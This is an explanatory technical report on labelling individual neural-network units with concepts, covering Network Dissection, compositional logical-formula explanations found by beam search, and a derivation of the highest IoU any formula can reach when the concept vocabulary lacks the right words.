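# Explaining neurons whose behaviour a fixed set of concepts cannot describe

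## Units, concepts and how a unit gets a label

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a scene, through several layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody decides what the intermediate results should stand for, and much interpretability research tries to work this out afterwards. One approach gives each piece of a network a short description, such as "responds to table lamps" or "responds to bicycle wheels". Large networks have thousands of pieces, so researchers have automated the job. The standard method takes a set of images in which people have marked lamps, wheels and many other things, compares those marks with the places where a piece is active, and returns the best match.

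A unit's label depends on the list of concepts that people marked. Some units respond to something that a person could describe after glancing at a dozen pictures but that no concept on the list expresses. These units still get a label, which can be badly wrong.

### Units and activation maps

In a convolutional network, the kind of image network that most of this work examines, a *unit* is one channel of one layer. A convolutional layer has a set of filters. Each filter slides over the layer's input and computes a number at each position, which is high where the input resembles the pattern the filter responds to. The numbers from one filter form a grid called the unit's *activation map*, and each number in the grid is an *activation*.

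Most papers call a unit a "neuron". *Describe-and-Dissect* (2024), a later labelling method, uses the word for a channel to match earlier work. The word is a little loose, because a channel applies the same filter at many positions and so produces many numbers per image.

The grid is usually much coarser than the image. A late layer may reduce a 224-by-224-pixel image to a 7-by-7 grid, and each of the 49 numbers depends on a large patch of the image, its *receptive field*. Layers also differ in how many units they have. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 256 units, while the corresponding layer of ResNet-18, which Mu and Andreas (2020) examined in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, has 512.

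Mu and Andreas also studied units outside vision, in a network that reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each unit in that network gives one number for the whole pair of sentences instead of a map. The method below applies to these units with little change, but it is easier to see with images.

### From a map to a mask

Comparing a unit with a concept requires a yes or no at every pixel, but the unit's activation map consists of a few dozen real numbers. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the method, converts the map into these yes-or-no values in two steps.

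They first enlarge the map to the size of the annotated image. They place each activation at the centre of its receptive field and fill in the pixels between by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four activations around it, with more weight on the nearer ones. The enlarged map is smooth and somewhat blurry, which is unavoidable when fifty thousand pixels are filled in from 49 activations.

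They then set a threshold at the value that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image of the dataset. With 10,000 images and a 7 by 7 grid, there are 490,000 activations, so the threshold falls just below the 2,450th largest. The unit's *activation mask* consists of every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.

Because each unit has its own threshold, a unit whose activations run to 50 and a unit whose activations never pass 2 end up with masks of about the same total size. The half per cent applies to the dataset as a whole, so a mask may cover a third of one photograph and none of the next hundred. The mask also discards the strength of each activation. A position that barely clears the threshold counts as much as the unit's strongest response, and a position just below the threshold doesn't count at all. Other thresholds are possible.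 Mu and Andreas set theirs at zero for their sentence network, so that any positive activation counts.

### The list of concepts

The comparison also requires a *probing dataset*, a set of annotated inputs on which one records a unit's activations. Bau and colleagues built theirs, Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled"), by merging five existing image collections and adding automatically generated colour names. Its labels fall into six categories.

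| Category | Number of labels | Average number of images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

Each label acts as a *concept*, which Mu and Andreas define as a function that returns 1 or 0 for each input. For images the inputs are pixels, so the concept "water" returns 1 for the pixels that annotators marked as water and 0 for the rest. A *primitive* is a concept that the method doesn't define from other concepts, and the full list of primitives is the method's *vocabulary*.

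A vocabulary reflects the purposes of the people who drew it up. Broden has many labels for objects and rooms, few for textures, and no category for shapes. When Bau and colleagues merged their collections, they wanted every label to correspond to an English word, so they pooled synonyms and dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". One collection marks a certain patch of pixels as "left front cat leg". If the cat is black, Broden labels the same pixels "cat", "leg" and "black", and doesn't record that the leg is at the front left. Bau and colleagues also removed 29 names they thought too general, such as "machine" for a car, and any label with fewer than ten images. These decisions are reasonable for someone who wants a tidy list, but they remove position and some broad classes, and a unit may well respond to either.

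Annotators gave scene and texture labels to whole images, so every pixel in a photograph of a kitchen counts as "kitchen", even the pixels that show the view through the window.

### Measuring the match

The score for a unit and a concept is *intersection over union*, or IoU: the area that the activation mask and the concept share, divided by the area that either of them covers. With M(x) for the mask on image x and L(x) for the pixels that carry the label,

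IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

where both sums run over the images of the dataset. A score of 1 means that mask and label coincide everywhere, and 0 means that they never touch.

For example, a dataset might have two images of 100 pixels each. A unit's mask covers 12 pixels of the first image and 8 of the second. The label "grass" covers 30 pixels of the first image and none of the second, which shows a car on a road. Ten of the 12 mask pixels in the first image lie on grass.

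- The intersection is 10 + 0 = 10 pixels.
- The union is (12 + 30 − 10) + (8 + 0 − 0) = 32 + 8 = 40 pixels.
- The IoU is 10 / 40 = 0.25.

The division comes after the sums, so this is not the average of the two images' separate scores, which would be about 0.16. Because not every image in Broden has every type of annotation, the sums include only images with at least one label from the concept's own category. "Car" and "grass" are both object labels, so the second image counts. If it had only colour labels, it would be excluded and the score would rise to 10 / 32, or about 0.31.

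IoU is a strict measure that gives a low score to any label much broader or narrower than the mask. Suppose that all 20 pixels of a mask lie on grass, but grass covers 500 pixels in the dataset. The score is 20 / 500 = 0.04, even though the unit never fires outside grass. Masks cover roughly half a per cent of the dataset, so a label that covers a tenth of it cannot score much above 0.05.

Bau and colleagues use this score to compare each unit with every concept in Broden, and they label the unit with only the concept that has the highest IoU, even if several score well. They call the unit a detector for that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. The arithmetic above partly explains why this threshold looks so low. They report that changing the threshold changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. Mu and Andreas ran the same procedure on the 512 units of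 their ResNet-18 and found that the best single label reached an average IoU of 0.059.

### How good the labels are

A network could spread every concept over many units, so Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are worth labelling. They took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes and rotated its output at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the 256 old ones. The rotation loses no information, and if the next step undoes it, the network computes exactly what it did before. But the number of distinct Broden concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. The original units are therefore special in some way, at least for the kinds of things that Broden names.

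Crowd workers also judged the labels. For each unit, they saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of those regions. The comparison included only units for which the workers accepted a human description from an earlier study, which showed that a person could describe them. The last convolutional layer had 194 such units out of 256, and workers accepted the automatic label for 71% of the 194. The first layer had 57 out of 96, and workers accepted the automatic label for 37% of the 57.

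A second group of workers accepted only 91% of the human descriptions for units in the last layer and 82% in the first. The automatic method therefore falls short of human descriptions by about 20 percentage points in the last layer and 45 in the first. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden's vocabulary, because its colours and textures were enough to match good descriptions for only a minority of units there. They say that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks.

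A low score would at least be a warning, but the method always picks the best entry on the list, even when none fits well. For a unit in the fourth layer of the same AlexNet, it chose "crosswalk", where the human description was "horizontal lines". The label is understandable because crosswalks consist of parallel stripes, but someone who relied on it would expect the unit to be related to streets.

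Mu and Andreas give more cases from ResNet-18. Unit 106 gets the label "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, above the threshold for a detector, though it responds to many kinds of sports fields. Another unit, which they describe as responding to things on grass, gets "lighthouse" at 0.034. A third responds to vertical rails, which Broden does not annotate. The labels also repeat. "Pool table" is the best match for 15 units and "house" for 12. A scene classifier seems unlikely to need 15 separate pool-table detectors, so many of these units probably do different things that the list can only roughly approximate with the same label. Mu and Andreas find far more variety when they allow formulas that join primitives with AND, OR and NOT.

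### Two units that are easy to describe

The rest of this report uses two invented units as test cases. One responds to the *sides of cylinders* and the other to *brown animals and foods*.

Anyone can point to the side of a tin can, the curved wall between the lid and the base. They can also find the corresponding surface on a candle, a factory chimney or a roll of kitchen paper without practice. The name of the object hardly matters. These objects share a shape, the surfaces are in the same place on that shape, and people recognise both in things they have never seen before.

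The class of brown animals and foods is stranger. It includes bears, deer, loaves of bread and chocolate cake, and probably no language has a single word for it. The phrase "brown animals and foods" is still clear, because its words are familiar and combine in an obvious way. A person sorting new pictures would include a brown horse and a gingerbread biscuit, and exclude a white horse and a brown shoe. A network might group such things because they have a similar colour and a similar soft texture, but a person can understand the description without knowing the reason for the grouping.

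Trained networks do contain units of this sort. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) had people describe thousands of units in free text and trained a model to do the same. One unit in a scene classifier is active on grass only when animals are nearby. Another responds to the top boundaries of horizontal objects. The paper's project page shows a unit from AlexNet's second layer that responds most strongly to horizontal lines along the lower edge of objects. Like the sides of cylinders, these boundaries are defined by geometry more than by what the object is.

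The real unit most similar to the second invented one responds to dog faces and cupcakes. Hernandez and colleagues class it among the units that detect things that look alike but are otherwise unrelated. Their model identified the dogs but not the cupcakes. They also mention a unit for splashes of water, which are common in photographs, and note that "splashes" has no clear equivalent in the concept lists of the earlier methods.

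In each of these cases, a person can say in a few words what the unit responds to, and an automatic method with a fixed vocabulary will return the closest entry it has. What should someone do when that vocabulary has no word for what the unit detects?

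## How to search for a logical formula and what the search finds

One option is to build the missing label from labels already on the list. Broden has no label for water that isn't blue, but its labels "water" and "blue" can be combined as "water AND NOT blue". Mu and Andreas turned this idea into a search procedure that later researchers still use as a baseline.

### Formulas as labels

The procedure returns a *logical form*, a formula built from primitives using AND, OR and NOT. Every primitive is a logical form, and applying an operator to logical forms gives another logical form. For example, "water", "water OR river" and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" are all logical forms. The *formula length* is the number of primitives, so these three have lengths 1, 2 and 3.

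A formula picks out pixels just as a primitive does. A pixel satisfies "A AND B" if it carries both labels, "A OR B" if it carries at least one of them, and "NOT A" if it lacks the label A. The pixels that satisfy a formula form a mask, and IoU compares this mask with the unit's activation mask exactly as before. The explanation of unit n is the formula L with the highest score:

explanation(n) = argmax IoU(n, L), where L ranges over the permitted formulas.

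With a maximum length of 1, this is the same as Network Dissection.

### Beam search

There are too many possible formulas to try them all. Mu and Andreas use the 1,105 concepts that annotators marked in ADE20K, one of the image collections inside Broden. Each new concept can join a formula in three ways (OR, AND, or AND NOT), which gives about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts if different orders count separately. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) estimates that scoring them all would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. There are more than 10³⁴ formulas of length 10.

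Mu and Andreas therefore use *beam search*, which extends only the most promising formulas:

1. Score every primitive and keep the ten with the highest IoU. These ten are the "beam".
2. Join every primitive to each formula in the beam, using each operator, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten new formulas with the highest IoU.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the maximum length, and return the best formula found.

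Each round scores about 33,000 formulas, so a search up to length 10 scores about 300,000, which is still slow. La Rosa and Gilpin timed a plain beam search with a beam of five and a maximum length of three. It took 5,929 seconds (about 100 minutes) per unit on a workstation with one graphics card. A layer of 512 units would take five weeks at that rate.

Beam search can miss the best formula because it never reconsiders a formula it has dropped, even if adding one more primitive would have made it the best. La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm, which guarantees the best formula, sometimes finds one that beam search missed.

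Adding one primitive at a time also restricts the shape of the formulas. The definition permits "(black AND cat) OR (white AND dog)", but the search cannot build it. Ending with "OR dog" would include dogs of every colour, and ending with "AND dog" would exclude the black cats. The other three primitives fail in the same way.

### Non-blue water, one primitive at a time

Unit 483 of the ResNet-18 responds to water that isn't blue. Mu and Andreas report an IoU of 0.14 for "water", 0.08 for "river", 0.006 for "blue" and 0.004 for "NOT blue". The last score is tiny because most of the dataset isn't blue, while the unit's activation mask covers only half a per cent of it. Even a unit that never fired on anything blue would score close to 0.005, so NOT is useful only when it excludes part of a narrower concept, such as blue water from "water".

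"Water" is the best single label. In the next round, "water OR river" scores 0.15, and in the round after that, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scores 0.16. Another figure in the paper gives 0.13 for the same formula. The pixel counts below are invented, but they reproduce the published scores for a mask of 1,000 pixels.

| Formula | Its pixels inside the mask | Its pixels outside the mask | IoU |
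|---|---|---|---|
| water | 370 | 1,640 | 370 / 2,640 = 0.14 |
| water OR river | 510 | 2,390 | 510 / 3,390 = 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 480 | 2,000 | 480 / 3,000 = 0.16 |

Here "river" raises the score even though it adds 750 pixels outside the mask and only 140 inside it. "NOT blue" then removes 390 pixels outside the mask, along with 30 inside it.

Let I be the current intersection and U the current union. If OR adds *a* pixels inside the mask and *b* pixels outside it, the new score is (I + a) / (U + b), which is higher than I / U exactly when a / b > I / U. If AND NOT removes *a* pixels inside and *b* outside, the score rises exactly when a / b < I / U. The current score is therefore the threshold for each new primitive. At a score of 0.14, a primitive joined by OR raises the score if it adds just 15 pixels inside the mask for every 100 outside. When scores are low, as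 they nearly always are for images, loosely related primitives are easily added to the formula.

"NOT blue" adds only 0.01 to the score, so it could be an accident of the data, but Mu and Andreas have some further evidence for it. The unit is one of the main contributors to the prediction "swimming hole", so they took a picture of a swimming hole and made the water blue. Their slides from a talk show that the prediction changed to "grotto" in the ResNet-18 and two other networks, and to "hot spring" in a fourth. Recolouring the water surely affects other units too, but the result is what we would expect if the colour matters to this one.

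### What longer formulas buy

Mu and Andreas ran the search on all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their ResNet-18. The network had learned to classify scenes from Places365, a large set of photographs sorted by type of scene. The mean IoU rose by 68%, from 0.059 at formula length 1 to 0.099 at length 10. Longer formulas improved it little, so Mu and Andreas used length 10 for the rest of their analysis of images.

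Some increase was inevitable, because a search with a maximum length of 10 can still return short formulas as well as longer ones. The average also hides large differences between units. The table gives the IoU at three maximum lengths for five units, with the descriptions that Mu and Andreas wrote after looking at the images. Except for unit 106, the units all come from their appendix, which lists the first 40 units rather than hand-picked examples.

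| Unit | Description by a person | Best single label | Length 1 | Length 3 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | screens | auditorium | 0.094 | 0.177 | 0.230 |
| 106 | sports fields | bullring | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0 | bars and surfaces | reception | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| 24 | beds, fireplaces and other things | fireplace | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| 32 | red things | red | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.069 |

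Unit 106, which Network Dissection mislabelled "bullring", is the method's best example. At length 10, the formula joins "bullring", "pitch", "volleyball court", "batters box", "baseball stadium", "baseball field", "tennis court" and "badminton court" with OR, then adds AND NOT "football field" and AND NOT "railing". The score more than triples, and anyone who reads the list will think of sports fields.

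The vocabulary has no general label for a sports field, and the formula is true only of the places it lists. The reader supplies the general idea. A person who had understood the list would expect the unit to respond to a cricket ground, but the formula predicts a response only if the annotators happened to use one of the eight names. "NOT football field" can remove only pixels that also carry one of the other names, such as a "pitch" in a photograph whose scene label is "football field", so it doesn't imply that the unit ignores football in general.

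For unit 0, the last seven primitives raise the score by 0.001. They include NOT "bottle" and NOT "drawer", from which a reader learns almost nothing about bars and counters. For unit 24, another seven primitives raise the score by 0.002, and two of them are "microwave". A reader has to go through both formulas and guess which primitives matter.

Unit 32 is more worrying, because the longer formula is a worse description. "Red" is the best single label, and Mu and Andreas describe the unit as responding to red things. At length 3 the search replaces it with "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring". At length 10 the formula also contains "throne room", "telephone booth", "big top" and "autobus", but still not "red". This is probably because "red" covers a huge number of pixels across the dataset, while each of these places covers few pixels and contains plenty of red, so a formula combining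 them gets a higher IoU.

Longer formulas also give units more distinct labels. Mu and Andreas found that 42% of the labels at length 1 belonged to a single unit, rising to 97% at length 3 and 100% at length 10. They see this as evidence that the units are much more specialised than Network Dissection suggested. They may be right, but with billions of formulas to choose from, two units with almost the same behaviour could easily get different ones. The formulas that recur are perhaps better evidence that units share a concept. Four units have "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)" as their best formula at length 3, and two have the one for non-blue water.

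### What a score of 0.099 means

A mean IoU of 0.099 means that, on average, the overlap between the formula and the mask is about a tenth of their combined area. If the two areas were the same size, 18% of the mask would lie inside the formula's area. Two unrelated areas of that size, each covering half a per cent of the dataset, would have an IoU of about 0.0025. The typical formula therefore scores about 40 times higher than chance but still misses most of the mask.

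Some units score low even with ten primitives. Unit 34, which responds to beds and shelves, reaches only 0.034, and unit 35 reaches 0.039. Both scores are below Bau and colleagues' threshold of 0.04 for a detector.

Mu and Andreas acknowledge that much of the units' behaviour remains unexplained, and they suggest three possible causes: noise in the activations, mistakes by the unit, and concepts that Broden lacks. IoU alone can't distinguish these causes. A unit that detects water but often wrongly fires on wet roads may get the same IoU as a unit that detects something nobody annotated.

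### What people saw in 128 units

Mu and Andreas also took a random sample of 128 units and compared the images that activated each unit with its length-10 formula. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31%) were *polysemantic*, which means that at least some of the things they responded to had no evident connection. The table breaks down the whole sample and gives an example length-3 formula for each kind.

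| Kind of unit | Number of units | Share of the sample | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction with related words | 50 | 39% | sink OR bathtub OR toilet |
| Abstraction with unrelated words | 28 | 22% | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| Specialisation | 10 | 8% | attic AND (NOT floor) AND (NOT bed) |
| Polysemantic | 40 | 31% | operating room OR castle OR bathroom |

When the words in a formula are related, they suggest a concept even to someone who has never seen the images. For example, "sink OR bathtub OR toilet" suggests bathroom fixtures, and "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower" suggests tall structures. A specialisation has the form "L1 AND NOT L2" and narrows a concept already in the vocabulary, as the formula for non-blue water does.

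The 28 units whose formulas combine unrelated words are the most relevant to the example of the sides of cylinders. A person can see what each unit's images have in common, but would not guess it from the formula alone. In their printed list of 40 units, Mu and Andreas describe one such unit as responding to dome-like things, and its length-3 formula is "cockpit OR wave OR viaduct". A unit for fences and horizontal lines gets "boxing ring OR corral OR bleachers", and one for debris gets "slum OR toilet OR pantry". Many of these units seem to depend on shape or arrangement, and Broden has no category for either. Roughly one unit in five was of this kind.

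These categories rest on the researchers' own judgement. They call a unit polysemantic when they look for a feature shared by the concepts in its formula and don't find one. Someone else might notice what a bakery, a bank vault and a shopfront have in common, and would then move the unit with that formula out of the polysemantic group. One reviewer of Mu and Andreas's paper complained that it included no experiments with end users, which might have shown how often people agree.

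### The vertical-rails unit

Unit 102 has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which combines three seemingly unrelated objects. The parts of the images that activate the unit show rows of upright bars, and Mu and Andreas conclude that it detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no annotations.

This formula names three things that commonly have rails. Cradles have bars along their sides, fire escapes have railings, and buses presumably qualify because of the posts between their windows. Pixels with these labels overlap the activation mask more than most pixels do, so each label meets the threshold for being added with OR. But the formula doesn't describe rails accurately. It includes the mattress in the cradle and the wheels of the bus, and it leaves out garden fences and prison cells. Broden has a label "railing", which appears in the formula for the sports-field unit, but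 the search didn't choose it here.

A formula's IoU doesn't show whether its words are misleading. The misleading formula has an IoU of 0.12 with only three primitives, which is higher than the average for formulas of ten. "Skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower", which a reader can understand at once, has an IoU of only 0.06.

Mu and Andreas also tried to use this formula to change a prediction. The unit contributes to the prediction "fire escape", so they pasted a cradle into a photograph of a street. According to their slides, the ResNet-18's prediction changed from "street" to "fire escape", and so did a DenseNet-161's. An AlexNet still predicted "street", and a ResNet-50 predicted "cradle". When they varied the size and position of the cradle, they found this example less reliable than a similar one in which they pasted an igloo into a corridor.

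The result fits the idea that the unit detects rails, but it fits the literal formula equally well, because a cradle is one of the three things in the formula. A better test would be to paste in something that has vertical rails but isn't in the formula, such as a picket fence. If the unit responded, "vertical rails" would be the better description, and if it didn't, the formula might be more accurate than it seems.

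### Units that read sentences

The procedure needs only a yes or no for each input, so it also works on text. Mu and Andreas applied it to their sentence network, whose input is a pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. They examined the 1,024 units of its last hidden layer on 10,000 pairs, leaving out units active on fewer than 500. The primitives recorded whether each of the 2,000 most common words, or each part of speech, appeared in the premise or in the hypothesis. Four more recorded how many words the two sentences shared. Besides AND, OR and NOT, they used an operator called NEIGHBORS for groups of words with similar meanings.

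Many formulas exposed crude shortcuts. One unit is active mainly when the hypothesis contains "nobody", and it pushes the network towards answering "contradicts". Mu and Andreas took the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The network's answer changed from "implies" to "contradicts", though the premise doesn't rule out the new hypothesis.

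Among the image units, those with a higher IoU tended to be active when the network was more accurate (a correlation of 0.31), but among the sentence units, those with a higher IoU tended to be active when it was less accurate (−0.60). If a formula about single words can capture what a unit does, the unit is probably relying on a shortcut. Mu and Andreas conclude that the relationship between accuracy and how easily units can be explained depends on which concepts the search can use.

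"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" lists unit 473 as "unclear" and reports that its primitives don't explain the unit well. The unit's formula requires the premise to contain a noun and the hypothesis not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Its IoU is 0.586, far higher than that of any image unit mentioned above, probably because the formula is true of almost every pair. Nearly every premise in the dataset describes people or things and so contains a noun, and few hypotheses contain the three excluded words. If a unit is active on 55% of all pairs, a formula that is true of every pair scores 0.55 without describing anything. For an image unit, a formula that is always true would score only 0.005. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the unit is active.

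### What the search leaves open

According to Mu and Andreas, the main limitation is that an explanation can't include a feature that the annotations lack. A better search or a longer formula doesn't help, because both use the same primitives. Annotated datasets are also expensive to collect. Mu and Andreas also left out relational operators such as ABOVE and BELOW, so their formulas can't express that one thing is on top of another.

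Mu and Andreas also warn that even if no unit's formula includes a concept, the network may still represent it, perhaps across many units at once. This matters most when someone is checking a network for bias, because they could easily mistake the lack of such a formula for evidence that the network is unbiased. A formula that does fit shows only a correlation between a unit and some labels, and Mu and Andreas say that it doesn't prove what causes the unit to fire.

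## Why the two example concepts do not fit

For any unit and vocabulary, there is a maximum IoU that a formula can reach, however long the formula and however good the search. This ceiling is low for the sides of cylinders. It is high for brown animals and foods, but only a long formula comes near it, and the search is likely to return a different formula. The derivation of the ceiling is original to this report and uses only the definitions of AND, OR, NOT and IoU.

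### Pixels with the same labels

Suppose a vocabulary contains only two primitives, "water" and "blue". Each pixel carries both labels, "water" alone, "blue" alone, or neither. A *cell* is the set of all pixels with the same combination of labels. There are at most four cells with two primitives, eight with three, and 2^k with k. Many cells are empty in practice, because labels such as "sky" and "bathtub" rarely occur on the same pixel.

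The value of AND, OR or NOT at a pixel depends only on the labels at that pixel. Two pixels in the same cell therefore get the same answer from every formula, so each formula covers a union of whole cells. Every union of cells can also be written as a formula, because a formula can pick out any cell by listing the labels that its pixels have and the labels that they lack, and OR can join these lists. For example, the union of the "water alone" and "blue alone" cells is "(water AND NOT blue) OR (blue AND NOT water)".

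If a unit fires on one pixel but not on another with the same labels, every formula gets one of the two wrong.

### The highest possible score

For each cell, let *a* be the number of pixels inside the unit's activation mask and *b* the number outside it. Let A be the size of the whole mask. A formula then has

IoU = Σa / (A + Σb),

where both sums run over the cells that the formula covers. The denominator is the mask plus everything that the formula covers outside it.

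Let L be the highest score that any set of cells can reach. For the best set, Σa = L(A + Σb), which rearranges to Σ(a − Lb) = LA. No other set can have a larger Σ(a − Lb), because it would score more than L. This sum is largest when it includes every cell where a − Lb is positive and leaves out every cell where it is negative. So the best formula covers a cell if a / b > L, or equivalently if the cell's active share, a / (a + b), exceeds L / (1 + L). Including a cell exactly at the threshold doesn't change the score.

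We don't know L in advance, but we can find it by sorting the cells by active share and adding them one at a time until the score stops rising. Here is an example with a mask of 100 pixels spread over three cells.

| Cell added | Active pixels | Inactive pixels | Active share | IoU so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 60 / 120 = 0.50 |
| Q | 30 | 70 | 0.30 | 90 / 190 = 0.47 |
| R | 10 | 190 | 0.05 | 100 / 380 = 0.26 |

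The ceiling is 0.50, which P reaches alone. The threshold is 0.50 / 1.50 = 0.33, and Q falls just short of it.

A low ceiling shows conclusively that the concepts cannot describe the neuron on that dataset, but a high ceiling is much weaker evidence that they can. Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts, many of them scene labels, so some combinations of labels probably occur in just one photograph. A formula built from such combinations can score well because it amounts to a list of particular photographs.

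### The sides of cylinders

Suppose annotators have marked a column, a can and a bottle, each as a whole object of 100 pixels. The unit fires on 30 pixels of each, all on the curved side, and nowhere else. The other 70 pixels show parts such as the base of the column, the lid of the can and the neck of the bottle.

The three relevant cells each have an active share of 0.30. "Column" alone scores 30 / 160 = 0.19, "column OR can" scores 60 / 230 = 0.26, and "column OR can OR bottle" scores 90 / 300 = 0.30. No formula can score higher, however many primitives it uses, because within each object the pixels on the side have the same labels as all the others.

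The figure of 30 pixels is arbitrary. When every relevant cell has the same active share, the ceiling equals that share, so if the sides took up 80 pixels of each object, the same formula would score 0.80. That would be a very high score in this field, but the formula would still cover the lids and the bottle neck, and someone who relied on it would wrongly expect the unit to respond to a photograph of a bottle cap.

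A new label can raise the ceiling only if it applies to some pixels in a cell and not to others. A label for the side would work. So would labels for the lid, the neck and the other parts, because the formula could remove them with AND NOT. Colours might also work by accident. If all three sides were red and everything else grey, "(column OR can OR bottle) AND red" would score 1.0 on this dataset but fail on green bottles.

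Even with a label for the sides of each object, the vocabulary would have no word for the shape they share, so candles, chimneys and rolls of kitchen paper would each need a separate entry. Unit 6, a real unit that Mu and Andreas describe as responding to domes, has a similar problem. Its best single label is "gazebo", at 0.049. The length-10 formula reaches 0.098 by joining "gazebo", "tent", "dome", "big top", "hut", "island", "butte", "mausoleum", "greenhouse" and "bandstand" with OR. The vocabulary contains "dome", but annotators presumably used it for the roofs of buildings and not for everything with that outline. To include the rounded top of a tent or hill, the formula has to include the whole tent or hill, and often the sky behind it.

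### Brown animals and foods

The unit for brown animals and foods fails for a different reason. Suppose the dataset shows five kinds of animal and five kinds of food, and annotators have labelled each kind by name, such as "dog", "deer" or "bread". Each kind has 100 brown pixels, all of which activate the unit, and 100 pixels of other colours, none of which do. The label "brown" covers 4,000 pixels in all. The 3,000 outside the animals and foods are spread over sixty other things, such as tables and doors, with 50 pixels each.

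| Formula | Length | Active pixels covered | Inactive pixels covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown | 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.25 |
| brown AND (dog OR bread) | 3 | 200 | 0 | 0.20 |
| brown AND NOT table AND NOT door | 3 | 1,000 | 2,900 | 0.26 |
| brown AND (nine of the ten kinds) | 10 | 900 | 0 | 0.90 |
| brown AND (animal OR food) | 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last formula can be written only if the vocabulary has general labels for animals and foods. Without them, the ceiling is still 1.0, because brown dogs, brown bread and the rest are separate cells in which every pixel is active, but a formula needs eleven primitives to reach it (the ten kinds plus "brown").

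With a maximum length of three, the best formula is "brown AND NOT table AND NOT door", or the same formula with two other exclusions. A reader would think that the unit detects a colour, with two unexplained exceptions. They would expect it to respond to soil, leather and wooden floors, and would be wrong about nearly three quarters of the pixels the formula covers. "Brown AND (dog OR bread)" is a far better hint, since every pixel it covers activates the unit, but it scores lower than "brown" alone because it misses eight of the ten kinds.

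A higher limit doesn't necessarily help. With a maximum length of ten, one formula scores 0.90, but the beam search described earlier would miss it. To build it, the search has to collect the nine kinds first and add "brown" last. After two primitives, "dog OR bread" scores only 200 / 1,200 = 0.17, while "brown AND NOT table" and 59 similar formulas score 0.253. Formulas of this second type fill all ten places in the beam, and the search builds every later formula from them. It ends with "brown" and nine exclusions, which scores 0.28.

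With other pixel counts, the search may include the objects but omit the colour, as it did for the unit that responds to red things. The same happened with unit 36, which Mu and Andreas describe as responding to complex white structures. Its length-10 formula, which scores 0.082, joins "boat", "ship", "lighthouse", "water tower" and six other names but omits "white", although the vocabulary contains that label.

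Even the formula that scores 0.90 has the same weakness as the list of sports fields. It predicts no response to a brown horse unless horses are among the nine kinds. A general label would give the correct prediction for the horse, as long as annotators apply the label to new kinds.

"Animal" and "food" both appear in formulas that Mu and Andreas print, so both words were in their vocabulary. Whether they would help here depends on how annotators used them. An annotator who outlines a dog and labels it "dog" has no reason to outline it again as "animal". Unless somebody adds the general label afterwards, "animal" will have a narrower meaning than usual, covering only the animals that nobody named more precisely, and "animal OR food" will miss anything labelled only "dog" or "bread".

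Colour labels also need some caution. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides each unit's activations into several ranges and searches for a formula for each range. Some ranges got labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few labels turned up for many units. The paper calls these "default labels", which the search returns when activations are random. A modest IoU doesn't show whether "brown" is the right label for a unit or part of a default label.

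### What "brown" applies to

The phrase "brown animals and foods" has two readings. It can mean animals and foods that are brown, or it can mean brown animals together with foods of any colour. A formula has to choose between them, and the brackets show which it has chosen:

- brown AND (animal OR food)
- (brown AND animal) OR food

The English "and" becomes OR in both, because a pixel qualifies if it belongs to either group. Translating it as AND would give "brown AND animal AND food", which matches almost no pixels.

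The unit in this report responds only to things that are brown, so the first formula in the list is correct. With general labels, it scores 1.0 on the dataset above. The other formula also covers the 500 food pixels that aren't brown, so it scores 1,000 / 1,500 = 0.67. If all the food in a dataset were brown, the two formulas would score the same, and only a picture of food that isn't brown, such as lettuce, could distinguish them.

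Published formulas can be ambiguous in the same way. In one of their lists, Mu and Andreas write the formula for non-blue water as "water OR river AND (NOT blue)". By the usual convention in logic, AND applies before OR, so this would mean any water, plus rivers that aren't blue. They mean "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which is how they write it elsewhere. In their search, each new operator applies to everything before it.

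### Grass around animals

A third unit, this time a real one, fires on grass near an animal but not on other grass. Hernandez and colleagues label it "grass around animals". A vocabulary that contains "grass" and "animal" but no relation between them cannot describe this behaviour.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pixels of grass, half of them near an animal, and the unit fires on exactly those 500. Annotators have marked all the grass and every animal. The label "grass" scores 500 / 1,000 = 0.50. "Grass AND animal" scores 0, because no pixel shows both. "Grass OR animal" scores less than 0.50, because it adds the animal pixels, on which the unit doesn't fire. Grass beside a cow has the same labels as grass in an empty park, so all the grass is in a single cell with an active share of 0.50, and no formula scores higher than "grass".

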